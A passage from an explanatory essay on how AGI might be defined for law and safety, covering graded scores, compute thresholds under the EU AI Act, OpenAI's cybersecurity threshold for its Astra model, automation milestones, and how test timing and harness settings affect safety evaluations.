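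Graded definitions partly address this criticism by putting the choices in writing. Anyone can see that the AGI Score gives mathematics 10 points and understanding other people's minds 2, and can argue for different numbers. The weights are still judgements about what matters, though, and 32 co-authors made them without asking the public.

Dropping the word could also suit the companies building AI. After Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said this was a way for a company to avoid regulation while it kept building more powerful models. His accusation is hard to prove, but rules do need a definite threshold. A law has to specify when a duty begins, a contract when a right ends, and a safety plan when a company must stop. A court or an auditor can't check a requirement like "more care as AI improves".

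Dates work well for licences and payments but badly for safety, because a dangerous ability could appear years before or after the date. Some laws set a threshold for computing power instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Inspectors can check that number fairly easily, but better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation.

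### Triggers for particular abilities

A trigger can also depend on a single ability. OpenAI's preparedness framework, its plan for handling severe risks, has a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Fried, a model reaches this threshold if it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. The company slowed the release to add safety tests and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the strongest cyber capabilities.

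OpenAI could take these steps without deciding whether Astra was AGI, even if its staff disagreed about that. But OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether its model had crossed it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review before release was voluntary and didn't amount to official clearance, and that Europe had no check before release. An independent panel like the one in the Microsoft contract would be more useful here, since its members would have a much narrower question to answer.

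Todd suggests several other abilities to watch, including automating coding, AI research, scientific research and most remote work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the automation of coding fairly exactly. Its "Automated Coder" could do all the coding for an AGI project and replace its entire software staff. This definition specifies most of what "AGI" leaves open, since the reference group is the project's own programmers, the cut-off is all of their coding work, and skill in other fields can't make up for bad code.

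For AI research, Todd proposes that the milestone comes when a project would slow down more if it stopped using AI than if it fired all its human researchers. A company won't fire all its researchers to test this, but it could run a smaller test by having some teams work without AI for a month, letting AI continue other projects alone, and comparing how far each falls behind.

A list of specific triggers covers only the dangers that its writers thought of, and it can miss several moderate abilities that could be dangerous together. A broad score could serve as a backstop. Whenever a model's overall score rose by a set amount, the company would have to search for dangerous abilities that weren't on its list. The exact amount wouldn't matter much, because a false alarm would mean a few weeks of testing rather than the loss of rights to a company's technology.

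An ability can also grow between tests. If it doubles every four months and a company tests for it every six, it can grow 2.8 times (2^1.5) from one test to the next. A trigger set at the dangerous level would often go off too late, so the company needs a warning level at about a third of the dangerous level.

The harness matters more for safety than for ranking models. OpenAI says changing two settings tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3, so a tester with the wrong settings could easily conclude that a model was below a threshold it had already passed. An attacker would have no reason to keep those settings. Safety testers should therefore use the most effective harness they can find, even though ARC Prize has good reasons to prefer a simple one for comparing companies.
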